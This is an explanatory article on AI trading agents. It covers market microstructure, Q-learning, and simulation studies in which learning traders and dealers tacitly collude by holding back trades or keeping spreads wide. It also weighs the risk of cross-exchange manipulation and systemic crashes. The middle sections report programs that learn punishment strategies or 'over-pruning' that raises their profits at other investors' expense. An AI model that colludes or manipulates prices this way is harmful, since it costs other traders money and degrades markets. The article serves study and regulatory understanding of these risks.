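# AI Trading Agents: Collusion, Market Manipulation Across Exchanges, and the Risk of Systemic Crashes

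## How automated markets and learning traders work

AI trading agents are computer programs that decide for themselves what to buy and sell in financial markets. Some learn their strategies by trial and error, while others run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their trading is a form of algorithmic trading, which also includes trading by programs that only follow rules people wrote. Economists and regulators have begun to ask whether these agents could come to cooperate at other traders' expense, push prices away from what assets are worth, and turn a fall on one exchange into a crash across several.

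### Orders, prices and liquidity

Most stock and futures exchanges keep an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell. A trader who can wait submits a limit order, which names a price and a quantity and sits in the book. A trader in a hurry submits a market order, which trades at once against the best offers waiting there. If two limit orders name the same price, the earlier one trades first. The book for a share might look like this:

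| | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $100.03 | 500 |
| | $100.02 | 300 |
| Offers to buy | $100.00 | 400 |
| | $99.99 | 600 |

The gap between the lowest offer to sell and the highest offer to buy is the spread, here two cents. Anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses those two cents to whoever posted the quotes. Market makers post quotes on both sides all day and make their money from the spread. People used to do this work. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs react in tiny fractions of a second, took over market making on most venues in the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). Part of the spread covers market makers' losses to traders who know something about the asset that the market makers don't. The more of these traders there are, the wider the spread has to be.

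Suppose a buyer now wants 700 shares immediately. The order takes 300 shares at $100.02 and 400 more at $100.03, leaving the cheapest remaining offer a cent higher than before. This change in price is the order's price impact. A market is liquid when large orders have little impact. Liquidity consists of waiting orders that traders can cancel instantly, so it may vanish just when many people want to sell.

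Economists often reduce price impact to one number. In a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985, a trader with private information hides among noise traders, whose orders carry no information about what the asset is worth. The market maker sees only the combined total and adjusts the price in proportion to it:

price change = λ × net order

The net order is purchases minus sales, and λ (lambda) is the impact coefficient, which is high in an illiquid market. If λ is a thousandth of a cent per share, net purchases of 10,000 shares raise the price by ten cents. It matters whether programs act together because ten traders who each buy 1,000 shares move the price as far as one trader who buys 10,000. A trader who buys 10,000 shares and then sells them gains nothing from the impact alone, since the sale lowers the price as much as the purchase raised it. A manipulator therefore needs other people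 to keep buying after the price has risen, or a second position whose value depends on that price.

### Arbitrage between venues

The same asset often trades in several places. If a large purchase lifts a share to $100.20 on one exchange while it still costs $100.02 on another, a fast trader can buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one, a practice called arbitrage. The buying raises the low price and the selling lowers the high one, until the gap no longer covers the cost of trading. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. When news arrives, their prices adjust at slightly different times, and the opportunity lasts a few milliseconds.

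An arbitrageur profits from a price gap between venues whatever caused it, so arbitrage spreads a manipulator's false price to other venues just as it spreads a price change caused by real news. Arbitrageurs trade quickly and often. Aldridge cites measurements from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed orders that ordinary trade data omit. They show that races to trade on out-of-date quotes last microseconds and make up a substantial share of trading volume.

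Many crypto venues use an automated market maker instead of an order book. It holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by formula. In the version that the exchange Uniswap popularized, the quantities x and y in the pool must satisfy x · y = k, where k is constant, and the price of the first asset is y/x. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, a token is priced at $100. A customer who removes 10 tokens must add about $1,010, an average of $101 a token, which raises the quoted price to about $102. Anyone can use the formula to compute a trade's price impact in advance. Because the formula contains no outside information, when the price elsewhere moves, the pool's price stays the same until an arbitrageur trades against it, at the expense of the people who put their assets into the pool.

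### Rules, trial and error, and language models

Foucault and colleagues sort trading programs by their job: making markets, arbitrage, trading on information, and splitting up big orders to limit their impact. For collusion and manipulation, the source of a program's strategy matters more than its job.

In a fixed-rule program, a person writes the trading strategy. The rule may be elaborate and may use a forecast from a machine-learning model, for example "if the model predicts a rise in the next five minutes, buy everything at the best offer", but the program still does only what the rule prescribes. With reinforcement learning, the programmer instead decides what the program can observe, which orders it may place and what counts as a reward (usually profit), and the program develops a strategy by trial and error. Goldstein warns in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the people who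 deployed the program may not have envisioned the strategy it develops.

Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary language and work largely from text. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a computational hydrologist in Canada who had never traded before describes building one. His system takes in news, web searches and social media, has a language model estimate how likely an event is, and looks for prices that differ from the estimate. A standard betting formula, the Kelly criterion, then sets the size of the stake. Real systems will often combine a model's judgement with fixed rules in this way. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) stress in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the language models in their experiments, unlike reinforcement learners, did not learn from payoffs through repeated trial and error. A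 developer can put past profits and losses into the model's instructions, but the model then reasons about them without itself changing.

### Q-learning

Much of the research on collusion uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in (a state, s) and a column for every action it can take (a). For a trader, the state might be the last price together with some news about the asset, and the action might be the size of an order. The entry Q(s,a) is the program's current estimate of the profit, now and later, from taking action a in state s. After each action the program receives a reward, finds itself in a new state s′, and updates the entry it has just used:

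Q(s,a) becomes (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [reward + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to all earlier experience. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the new state's row, which is the value of the best action the program knows of from there. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much that future value counts now. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 2, the best entry in the new row is 6, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (2 + 5.7) = 5.27, which is higher than the old entry because the action did better than the table predicted.

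γ is the key parameter for collusion. A program may have a reason to pass up a profit now to avoid a fight with its rivals later if γ is near one, but not if γ is zero, because then only the immediate reward enters the table.

The program also needs a way to choose actions while the table is still mostly wrong. If it always picks the highest entry (exploitation), it may settle on a mediocre action and never find a better one. So with some probability it picks an action at random (exploration), and the programmer usually lets that probability shrink as the estimates improve. The speed of that decline matters because once exploration has faded, the program may never retry an action that did badly in its first few trials, even if those results were bad luck.

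According to well-established theory, a single Q-learning program's table converges on the correct values if its surroundings do not change, it explores enough, and its learning rate falls suitably. This theory does not cover a market full of learners, because each program's surroundings include the others, which change as they learn. Goldstein, an economist at the Wharton School, notes that economists have not established notions of equilibrium for markets of learning programs as they have for rational human traders. Researchers therefore study learning programs by running them in simulated markets. These programs are usually much simpler than a commercial system, which would replace the table with a neural network that can handle far more states.

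A market can work well even when its traders are simple. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid at random, barred only from trades that lose money, and the market still captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as one with human traders. She adds that this result depended on the random traders' errors being independent. Programs that learn from similar data, or run on the same model, may all make the same error at once.

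### Collusion, manipulation, crash and crisis

Collusion means that rivals limit competition among themselves and earn more as a result. It is explicit if they communicate and agree to do this, and tacit if it happens without agreement or communication. Regulators have relied on this distinction. According to Goldstein, they reason that human traders would find it hard to sustain collusion without talking, so they look for evidence of communication or intent. Programs that reach the same result by separately updating their own tables would leave no such evidence.

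Market manipulation is trading, or placing orders, to create a false price or a false impression of supply or demand. A trader may buy to start a price rise, wait for others to follow, and sell to them near the top. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them. The orders give a false impression of supply or demand, and other traders move the price by reacting to it. Manipulation does not require collusion, since one trader can do it alone, and traders can also collude without manipulating the market.

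A flash crash is a very large price fall that happens and mostly reverses within minutes. A systemic crisis is a failure that stops the financial system from providing payment, credit or clearing to the rest of the economy. Clearing institutions stand between buyer and seller and guarantee that both get what they are owed. A market move can be violent without coming close to a systemic crisis. After Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in early 2026, some hedge funds unwound positions that many of them shared. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), hedge funds cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, and the yield on ten-year bonds rose by 0.74 percentage points. The markets absorbed these moves, and the committee saw no evidence that banks were restricting lending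 to protect their capital.

### Three claims in one scenario

The scenario that worries people combines three claims: trading agents collude, their collusion moves prices across venues, and the price move grows into a systemic crisis. Good evidence for one of these claims gives very little support to the other two, although people often present them as a single story.

There is evidence of collusion from simulations. In experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji, for instance, trading programs colluded without communicating with each other. Goldstein thinks such results carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because being in a laboratory does not in itself change how a program behaves. The same program would presumably behave the same way in the same surroundings, but these programs learned from a simulated exchange, and a real one has more traders,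 more rules and more kinds of news. Evidence from real markets is scarce because, as Goldstein says, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

Informed traders who collude in these experiments trade less on what they know, to avoid spoiling the price for each other. This harms everyone else by making the market less liquid and its prices less informative, but it does not push the price up or down. Pushing a price up and selling to those who follow is manipulation, which the same researchers studied with a more elaborate learner that can anticipate events and plan ahead. To establish manipulation across venues in a real market, an investigator would need order records from every venue involved and some way of matching the accounts.

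Whether a price fall becomes systemic depends mostly on factors outside the trading programs: who bears the losses, how much they have borrowed and from whom, and whether the lenders can cope. Once prices have fallen, it makes little difference whether the cause was collusion, a war or a typing error.

No known event has combined collusion between trading programs, manipulation across exchanges, and a systemic crash. In the flash crash of May 2010, high-frequency programs amplified a fall that they had not started, but nobody has traced the crash to collusion between learning programs, and it did not lead to a systemic crisis. The lack of recorded cases is stronger evidence against a past systemic crisis of this kind than against collusion. A systemic crisis would be impossible to overlook, but programs could be tacitly colluding now without anyone having noticed.

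### How much AI trades today

In a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand and colleagues cite Foucault and colleagues to put algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" at 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. The phrase "based on machine learning" is probably too strong, because the chart of market shares in Foucault and colleagues' book covers *all* algorithmic trading. The figure is also old. The chart uses data that Goldman Sachs published in 2018 and ends around 2016, and WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl*, which includes London figures for the first quarter of 2010, already puts automated trading at 60 to 75% of daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange. The safest interpretation of 60–70% is the share of trading in which a computer handles the order.

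When a pension fund manager decides to buy a share and has a program split the purchase into small pieces, the whole purchase counts as algorithmic, even though a person made the investment decision. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn't taken over the financial markets. Yet* (2019) criticizes the confusion between using algorithms to carry out trades and using them to choose investments. It puts the holdings of funds that let quantitative models choose their investments at $932 billion, or 1.3% of the world's investable shares at the time. Their share of trading could be higher, since they may trade more often than other funds.

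Reinforcement learning is already used in real markets for narrow tasks. Foucault and colleagues cite Aiden, a system that Royal Bank of Canada uses to carry out large orders. Nasdaq has an order type, the Dynamic Midpoint Extended Life Order, for which a reinforcement-learning system adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade. The US securities regulator approved it in 2023. Neither program decides which shares a customer should own. Foucault and colleagues also report a survey by the Dutch markets regulator in which trading firms said that 80% to 100% of their algorithms relied on machine learning. They add that it is unclear whether the learning only produces forecasts for fixed rules or whether some of the programs learn their own strategies. This distinction is central to assessing the risk of tacit collusion.

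In March 2026, a Bank of England committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. This is consistent with the Dutch figure, because the committee meant complex deep-learning, generative and agentic systems (agentic systems act on their own over many steps), and a modest forecasting model is none of these. Firms had in effect judged that such systems were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk. The committee did not expect this to last. It judged that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and noted that a firm deciding whether to use agentic AI has little reason to consider the harm to others from a market more prone to sharp moves. It asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

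The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. That figure covers AI used for any purpose, including customer service and fraud detection. A new round of the survey, which covers agentic AI, is under way. Results are expected at the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

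Autonomous agents are easiest to find on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, but the data on them are poor. The hydrologist's commentary for CNA cites an estimate that AI agents run more than 30% of Polymarket wallets. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* cites an analysis in which bots of every kind make up 5% of wallets and 75% of volume. Every AI agent is a bot, so the two estimates cannot both be right if they use the same definitions and dates. The data firm Bitquery (2026), which examined all the trades from September 2025 to mid-August 2026, also found that a very small number of wallets did most of the trading. It looked at each wallet's trading hours and the pauses between its trades, which can show that a wallet is automated but not whether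 the software learns, consults a language model or follows fixed rules. Fixed rules would be enough to earn a good part of the profits. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that arbitrage traders made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year by exploiting inconsistent prices.

The hydrologist's sharper point is that the Bank's committee monitors regulated firms, while he built his system at home in six days and had no duty to report it to anyone. This gap in oversight is real, and a survey of banks and insurers will not cover systems like his. However, he gives no trading results, and his forecast that most liquid markets will consist of machines trading against each other within three years is a guess.

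## How learning traders come to collude without communicating

### Two traders who could earn more by holding back

Traders can collude without exchanging a word if each of them expects that cheating today will cost more later than it brings in now. Suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and every unit that either of them buys pushes the price up by $1. A trader who buys x units earns

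x × (12 − total bought by both)

If the two traders compete, each chooses the order that earns it the most given what the other buys, and both end up buying 4 units. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither trader can earn more by changing only its own order. As a cartel, they would buy only 3 units each, and the price would rise less. However, a trader who expects the other to buy 3 units earns the most by buying 4.5.

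| | Units bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8.00 | $16 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 3 and 3 | $6.00 | $18 each |
| One cheats | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 for the cheat, $13.50 for the other |

If they trade only once, both have a reason to cheat and the cartel fails. Repeated trading can sustain it. Suppose each trader buys 3 units as long as the other does the same, and goes back to 4 for good after any cheating. A trader who cheats then gains $2.25 once (20.25 − 18) and loses $2 in every later round (18 − 16). With the discount factor γ from the Q-learning formula, the later losses are worth 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ/(1 − γ) today. If γ is about 0.53 or more, these losses are at least $2.25, which is enough to deter cheating. Researchers often set γ at 0.95, which makes the later losses worth $38.

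The collusion index shows where a result lies between the two benchmarks:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, the index is (profit − 16)/2. If both traders buy 3.5 units, each earns $17.50 and the index is 0.75. The index makes differences in profit look larger than they are, because a trader earns $16 at an index of 0 and $18 at an index of 1, which is only 12.5% more.

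### The first experiments, with product prices

Economists first saw learning programs do something like this when the programs set product prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let two Q-learning programs sell competing products. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. In the experiment's units, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The programs settled well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to reward cooperation and punish cheating.

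The high prices are easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found prices about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In 98% of the pairs, prices returned to their old pattern after a forced price cut.

It was unclear whether this would carry over to trading. A shop can see its rival's prices, but a trader usually sees only the market price, which also reflects noise traders' orders and the market maker's guesses. If the price jumps, a rival may have cheated, or someone may have placed a large order for unrelated reasons.

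### A simulated market with four kinds of participant

The main experiment on trading is by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They extended Kyle's model. In each period the participants trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders know exactly what the asset will pay. In the experiments these are Q-learning programs, usually two of them.
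- Noise traders submit a random order. Its typical size, σ, measures how noisy the market is.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, and a parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly they do so. They stand for retail investors who follow chart patterns, or pension funds that hedge a short-term risk.
- The market maker sees the combined order of the informed and noise traders and sets the price. It tries to avoid being left with a large position and to keep the price close to the true value, and it learns from the last 10,000 periods.

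With ξ at 500, the information-insensitive investors absorb nearly all the orders, and the price moves almost exactly in proportion to the total order. This matches the worked example above, except for the units. As ξ approaches zero, the price becomes the market maker's best estimate of the true value, as in Kyle's original model.

Each program observes the last price, the last true value and the current true value. It needs the last value as well as the last price because a large price move is suspicious only if the value did not justify it. The table has 3,100 rows, one for each combination of 31 possible prices, 10 possible last values and 10 possible current values. It has 15 columns, one for each order size the program can choose. These sizes range from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, which in the worked example would be 2.9 to 4.1 units. The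 discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.01.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session counted as converged only after neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. Convergence took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

### What the programs earned and who paid

With many information-insensitive investors (ξ = 500) and very little noise (σ = 0.1), the average collusion index was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. Each program made about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In a much noisier market (σ = 100), each program again made about 54, but noise traders lost 20 and information-insensitive investors lost 88. The market maker broke even in both cases.

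The index was high at both of these noise levels and lower between them. Goldstein describes the middle range as free of collusion, while the paper describes collusion there as weaker.

An index of 0.75 is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because the menu of orders is so narrow. By the arithmetic of the worked example, two programs that picked orders from it at random would score about 0.7. Other evidence that the programs learned to collude comes from the quiet market, where the index dropped to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the last price from what the programs could observe. This shows that the menu did not force the programs to hold back, and that they stopped doing so once they could no longer monitor each other through the price.

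In the simulations, more collusion also went with less informative prices, lower liquidity and larger pricing errors. In the worked example, the price starts $12 below the true value. Competing traders push it up by $8 and a cartel by only $6, so other people learn less from the price when traders collude. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by comparing the variance of informed orders with the variance of noise. If informed traders cut their orders by a quarter, from 4 to 3, this measure falls by 44%. More traders made collusion harder. The index fell as the number of programs rose from two to nine, though in the quiet market it fell only from four programs upwards.

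### Price-trigger strategies

In the quiet market, the programs traded cautiously because each had learned to react to the price. A trader with a price-trigger strategy trades cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, and then trades aggressively for a while as punishment. Edward Green and Robert Porter described this kind of collusion in 1984 for firms that cannot see what their rivals do.

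A large noise order moves the price just as a cheating rival would, so traders using this strategy sometimes punish when nobody has cheated. With more noise, they must either punish constantly or set the threshold so high that real cheating goes unpunished. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders in their model can sustain a price-trigger equilibrium only if noise is low and ξ is large enough, meaning there are many information-insensitive investors.

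The programs know nothing of this theory, or even that they have rivals. Dou and colleagues explain the learning process as follows:

1. At first all the programs choose mostly at random. Against a rival that trades at random, large orders pay well, so their entries in the table rise.
2. As exploration fades, all the programs place large orders at the same time. Profits fall, and these entries sink in every row.
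3. Occasional random tries reveal that small orders now earn more in periods that follow a moderate price move. When both programs act on this, the next price move is moderate too. The same situation comes round again, and the entry for cautious trading keeps rising.
4. After a large price move, the highest entry is still the one for aggressive trading. This acts as the punishment, although nobody designed it as one.

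Dou and colleagues tested whether the programs behaved like this by interfering after learning had finished. They first added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the programs. When this order was 0.25% of the size of a typical informed order, the programs did not react. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each led to a burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker burst one period later. The first burst was about the same size each time, as one would expect if a threshold triggered it.

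The researchers also forced one of the two programs to trade more aggressively for one period. That program earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual.

In the quiet market, the index rose as the discount factor γ rose from 0.05 to 0.95, which is also consistent with programs holding back because of what happens later.

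The simulation gives good evidence for a price-trigger strategy, but only with so little noise that few real markets can match it. By the paper's formulas, an informed trader orders between 125 and 167 units when the asset's value is one standard deviation from its average. A noise level (σ) of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of that order. Price-trigger collusion remained the main outcome up to a σ of about 2.7, which is still only around 2% of the order.

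It is also uncertain how well the punishment deters cheating. Tests by Dou and colleagues suggest that no small change of strategy would raise profits, but they don't rule out that a larger one would. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this directly in the product-pricing market by freezing each program's strategy and computing the best possible response to it. The standard one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and his co-authors had found, but the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by deviating, but the programs had never found these deviations. Forcing a program to raise its price also provoked the same reaction as forcing it to cut, which is odd for a punishment, since a higher price helps the rival.

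These results show that a program can react to a forced deviation just as a cartel member would, without making cheating unprofitable in general. They are about product prices, so they do not refute the trading experiment.

### Over-pruning

In noisier markets the programs still earned more than competing traders, but in this case because they had wrongly learned to treat aggressive trading as a bad strategy.

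Suppose a program's table values an aggressive order at 10 and a cautious one at 8, and both values are correct on average. Leave future profits aside and set the learning rate α at 0.1. The program places the aggressive order, a noise trader happens to buy at the same time, the price jumps, and the program loses 15. The new entry is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−15) = 7.5

This is below 8, so the program switches to the cautious order. Unless it explores, it never places the aggressive order again, so its entry for that order stays at 7.5.

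Now suppose the program instead makes a profit of 35, which is as far above the average of 10 as the loss of 15 was below it. The entry rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 35 = 12.5, which is too high. But the program keeps placing the aggressive order, because it has the highest entry, and later results of about 10 bring the entry back down. After bad luck, the program stops placing the order, so no later results correct the entry. This affects aggressive orders most because noise has a greater effect on their profits.

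Dou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so each result changes a program's estimates much less. With the figures above, a program would need nine such losses in a row to rate the aggressive order below the cautious one. The error therefore requires a lot of noise or a very long time, and the simulations had both.

A program that makes this mistake alone lowers its own profit, but if both programs make it, they trade like a cartel and both earn more. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as distinct from collusion through "artificial intelligence", which relies on price triggers.

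The forced-deviation test gave a different result in the noisy market. When the researchers made one program trade more aggressively, it earned more at the other's expense, and the other did not retaliate in the next period, so cheating was profitable. The discount factor also had little effect.

The same pattern appeared at both noise levels when there were few information-insensitive investors (ξ = 5). Dou and colleagues attribute this to the market maker, who in such a market should care more about finding the true value, which gives informed traders a reason to hide what they know. This explanation fits their theory better than it fits the simulation. By their own formula, the market maker at ξ = 5 still gives its estimate of the true value less than half a percent of the weight in the price. The market looks more like the first one at a hundredth of the size, with profits of 0.54 per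 program instead of 54. At that size, noise of 0.1 is no longer tiny compared with the programs' orders, which alone may explain why price triggers failed.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) independently reproduced over-pruning. They ran Q-learning programs in a Kyle market, and the amount the programs traded was 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Tran and Yu then copied the running market and forced one trader to deviate in the copy, keeping random events the same in both versions. The rival did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Programs with a discount factor of zero, which ignore future profits and so cannot be deterred by punishment, restricted their trading even more.

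In a version with a tenth of the noise, the rival did react to a deviation, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. The price-trigger result therefore has less independent support than the over-pruning result.

### Is this collusion or ordinary trading?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion", which he counts 322 times, including variants. He argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, and the paper's abstract says that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

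Part of this is a dispute about what "collusion" means. Dou and colleagues define it by what traders do. Under their definition, colluding traders earn more than competing traders would, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Many economists use the word similarly, though lawyers generally do not.

The title of Brown's column makes a more substantial claim, that this is just normal market behaviour. Informed traders do routinely hold back to limit their price impact, but the competitive benchmark already allows for this, so the index counts only restraint beyond that level. In the worked example, the competing traders buy 8 units between them and leave a third of the price gap open because each accounts for its own price impact.

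The objection is stronger against over-pruning. If two programs independently make the same mistake, and neither would react to a rival that stopped making it, calling them a cartel is strange. Dou and colleagues accept that Calvano and his co-authors might not count this as collusion, but reply that it is as robust as collusion sustained by punishment and does much the same damage to the market. That is a good reason to worry about over-pruning, but it needs a different remedy, because a regulator who breaks up cartels by making punishment harder would not affect programs that do not punish.

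### Would real trading programs behave this way?

Q-learning is slow. If a program made one decision per second during New York trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000. The program would also have to place millions of random orders with real money. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs need extensive exploration to reach collusion, and that this exploration is costly to a firm.

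Dou and colleagues reply that firms would train such programs in simulated markets before letting them trade. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) makes the same assumption about pricing programs, because learning in a live market would be impractical. This deals with the problem of speed, but competing firms would each train their own program in their own simulator, whereas in the experiments two programs train against each other for millions of periods.

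Product-pricing programs that learn to collude with each other collude much less with programs they did not train with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the strategies of programs from separate training runs and matched them with each other, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and his colleagues had found a similar drop, but their programs were still learning, and collusion partly recovered. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, also describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market.

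Price-trigger strategies may be just as fragile, since both traders need compatible thresholds for a suspicious price. Over-pruning should survive a change of partner better, because each program carries the error in its own table and will trade too cautiously against an unfamiliar trader as well. Slow learning doesn't guarantee competition either. According to HEC Paris' *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, market-making programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete, and until then they charge too much.

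Another objection is that the experiments use the same algorithm for competing traders. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) argues that most research on algorithmic collusion does this, and that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in pricing. In Wharton's interview with Dou and Goldstein, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein replies that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it. He and his co-authors also ran experiments in which the programs had different learning rates or learned which rate to use, and others in which the market maker was also a Q-learning program. But the informed traders were still all Q-learners, so these experiments do not show what happens when a Q-learner meets a competitor that uses a completely different method.

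Better learning removes some kinds of collusion. Tran and Yu changed their Q-learning programs so that after each period they also updated the entries for orders they had not placed, using the profit those orders would have made. Over-pruning disappeared, because a program no longer had to repeat an aggressive order to find out that it had been unlucky the first time. Dou and colleagues object that this method is reliable only with accurate knowledge of how the market works. Still, a trading firm with good order-book data can often estimate what a somewhat larger order would have cost, so a rough version seems feasible. More exploration can also help. The survey reports that price-setting Q-learning programs did not collude when they explored enough.

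Collusion through punishment is harder to attribute to poor learning. Dou and colleagues say that giving their programs more information, such as a longer price history, strengthened price-trigger collusion and raised profits. Experiments with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, gave similar results. In these experiments, two programs each have to sell a large holding of the same asset, and each one's sales lower the price for the other. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes earlier work by Lillo and Macrì, who found that such programs sold at a lower cost than competition would allow, and by Koulouris and Campajola, who found that this happened more often and lasted longer when the programs could use the history of the sale. In the paper's own experiments, the programs also responded punitively when one of them departed from the learned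 pattern.

Results with other learners are mixed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, deep reinforcement learning reached a cooperative outcome only in some runs. Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, and those that traded against copies of themselves learned fixed habits and ignored their rivals. By contrast, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning bidders in simulated electricity markets kept profits above the competitive level, particularly when the network limited power flow. That paper calls its results an alarm bell but not conclusive.

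The trading experiments are thus strong evidence that learning programs can hold back without communicating, but much weaker evidence about how often competing firms' programs would do so. They also suggest that simple remedies may not work. Limiting the programs' memory would make price triggers harder to learn, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

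## Collusion among learning market makers

Market makers who collude keep their spreads wide, whereas informed traders who collude trade less on what they know. Wide spreads raise costs for everyone who trades with the market makers, including people with no private information about the asset. If the spread on a share goes from two cents to four, each buyer pays a cent more per share and each seller receives a cent less.

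### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, or steps of 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that these dealers avoided odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is an even eighth, the spread is at least 25 cents, twice the smallest possible spread. According to *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022), people took the finding as evidence of tacit collusion, and it was a major reason for the switch from fractions to prices in cents around 2000.

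Dealers could have formed this habit without an agreement. In a 1997 model by Kandel and Marx, competition with such large price steps has several stable outcomes, and even eighths serve as a focal point, an option people settle on because it stands out. Learning programs have no such conventions, but they can get stuck at a wide spread for other reasons.

### What two learning dealers charge

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, let two Q-learning programs compete as dealers. In each round, one customer wants to buy one share, which is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability. The dealers quote prices at the same time, without knowing the share's value. The customer values the share at its true value plus a random personal component with a standard deviation of 5. She buys at the lower quote if it is below her valuation, and the dealers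 split the sale if their quotes are equal.

The share is worth 2 on average, but a dealer who charged 2 would lose money, because customers buy more often when the share is worth 4. The competitive price, at which the dealer breaks even, is 2.68. At that price, a customer buys about 60% of the time if the share is worth 4 and about 30% of the time if it is worth 0, so two-thirds of the shares sold are worth 4 and the average value of a sold share is about 2.68. Two dealers who understood the game would undercut each other until they were within a step or so of the competitive price.

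The programs started with no knowledge of the game. Each could choose among 139 prices, in steps of 0.1, and kept a running estimate of the profit from each price. In each of 1,000 runs, the two programs had settled on the same price as each other after a million customers. These prices averaged 4.97, and no run reached the competitive price.

HEC Paris's summary of the research describes the programs' prices as sometimes almost twice the competitive level. The spread increases more than fourfold, because a customer pays 0.68 more than the share is worth on average at the competitive price of 2.68, and 2.97 more at the programs' price of 4.97. By the paper's formulas, customers buy 29% of the time at the higher price instead of 45%, so about a third of trades are lost. A monopolist would charge about 6.5, but two dealers who both charge 5 would together earn 87% of a monopolist's profit.

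### Why the price stops falling

These programs can't use price-trigger strategies because they have no record of past prices to react to. Colliard and colleagues therefore say that the high prices are not tacit collusion. They attribute them to the programs never learning that undercutting is profitable.

When both dealers charge 5, each earns 0.30 per customer on average. A dealer that cut its price to 4.9 would get every sale and earn an average of 0.59. But about 70% of the time, the customer walks away and the dealer earns nothing. About 21% of the time the dealer sells a share worth 4 and makes 0.9, and about 8% of the time it sells a worthless share and makes 4.9. A program that tries 4.9 a few times will mostly earn nothing and may rate the price as bad, which is close to over-pruning.

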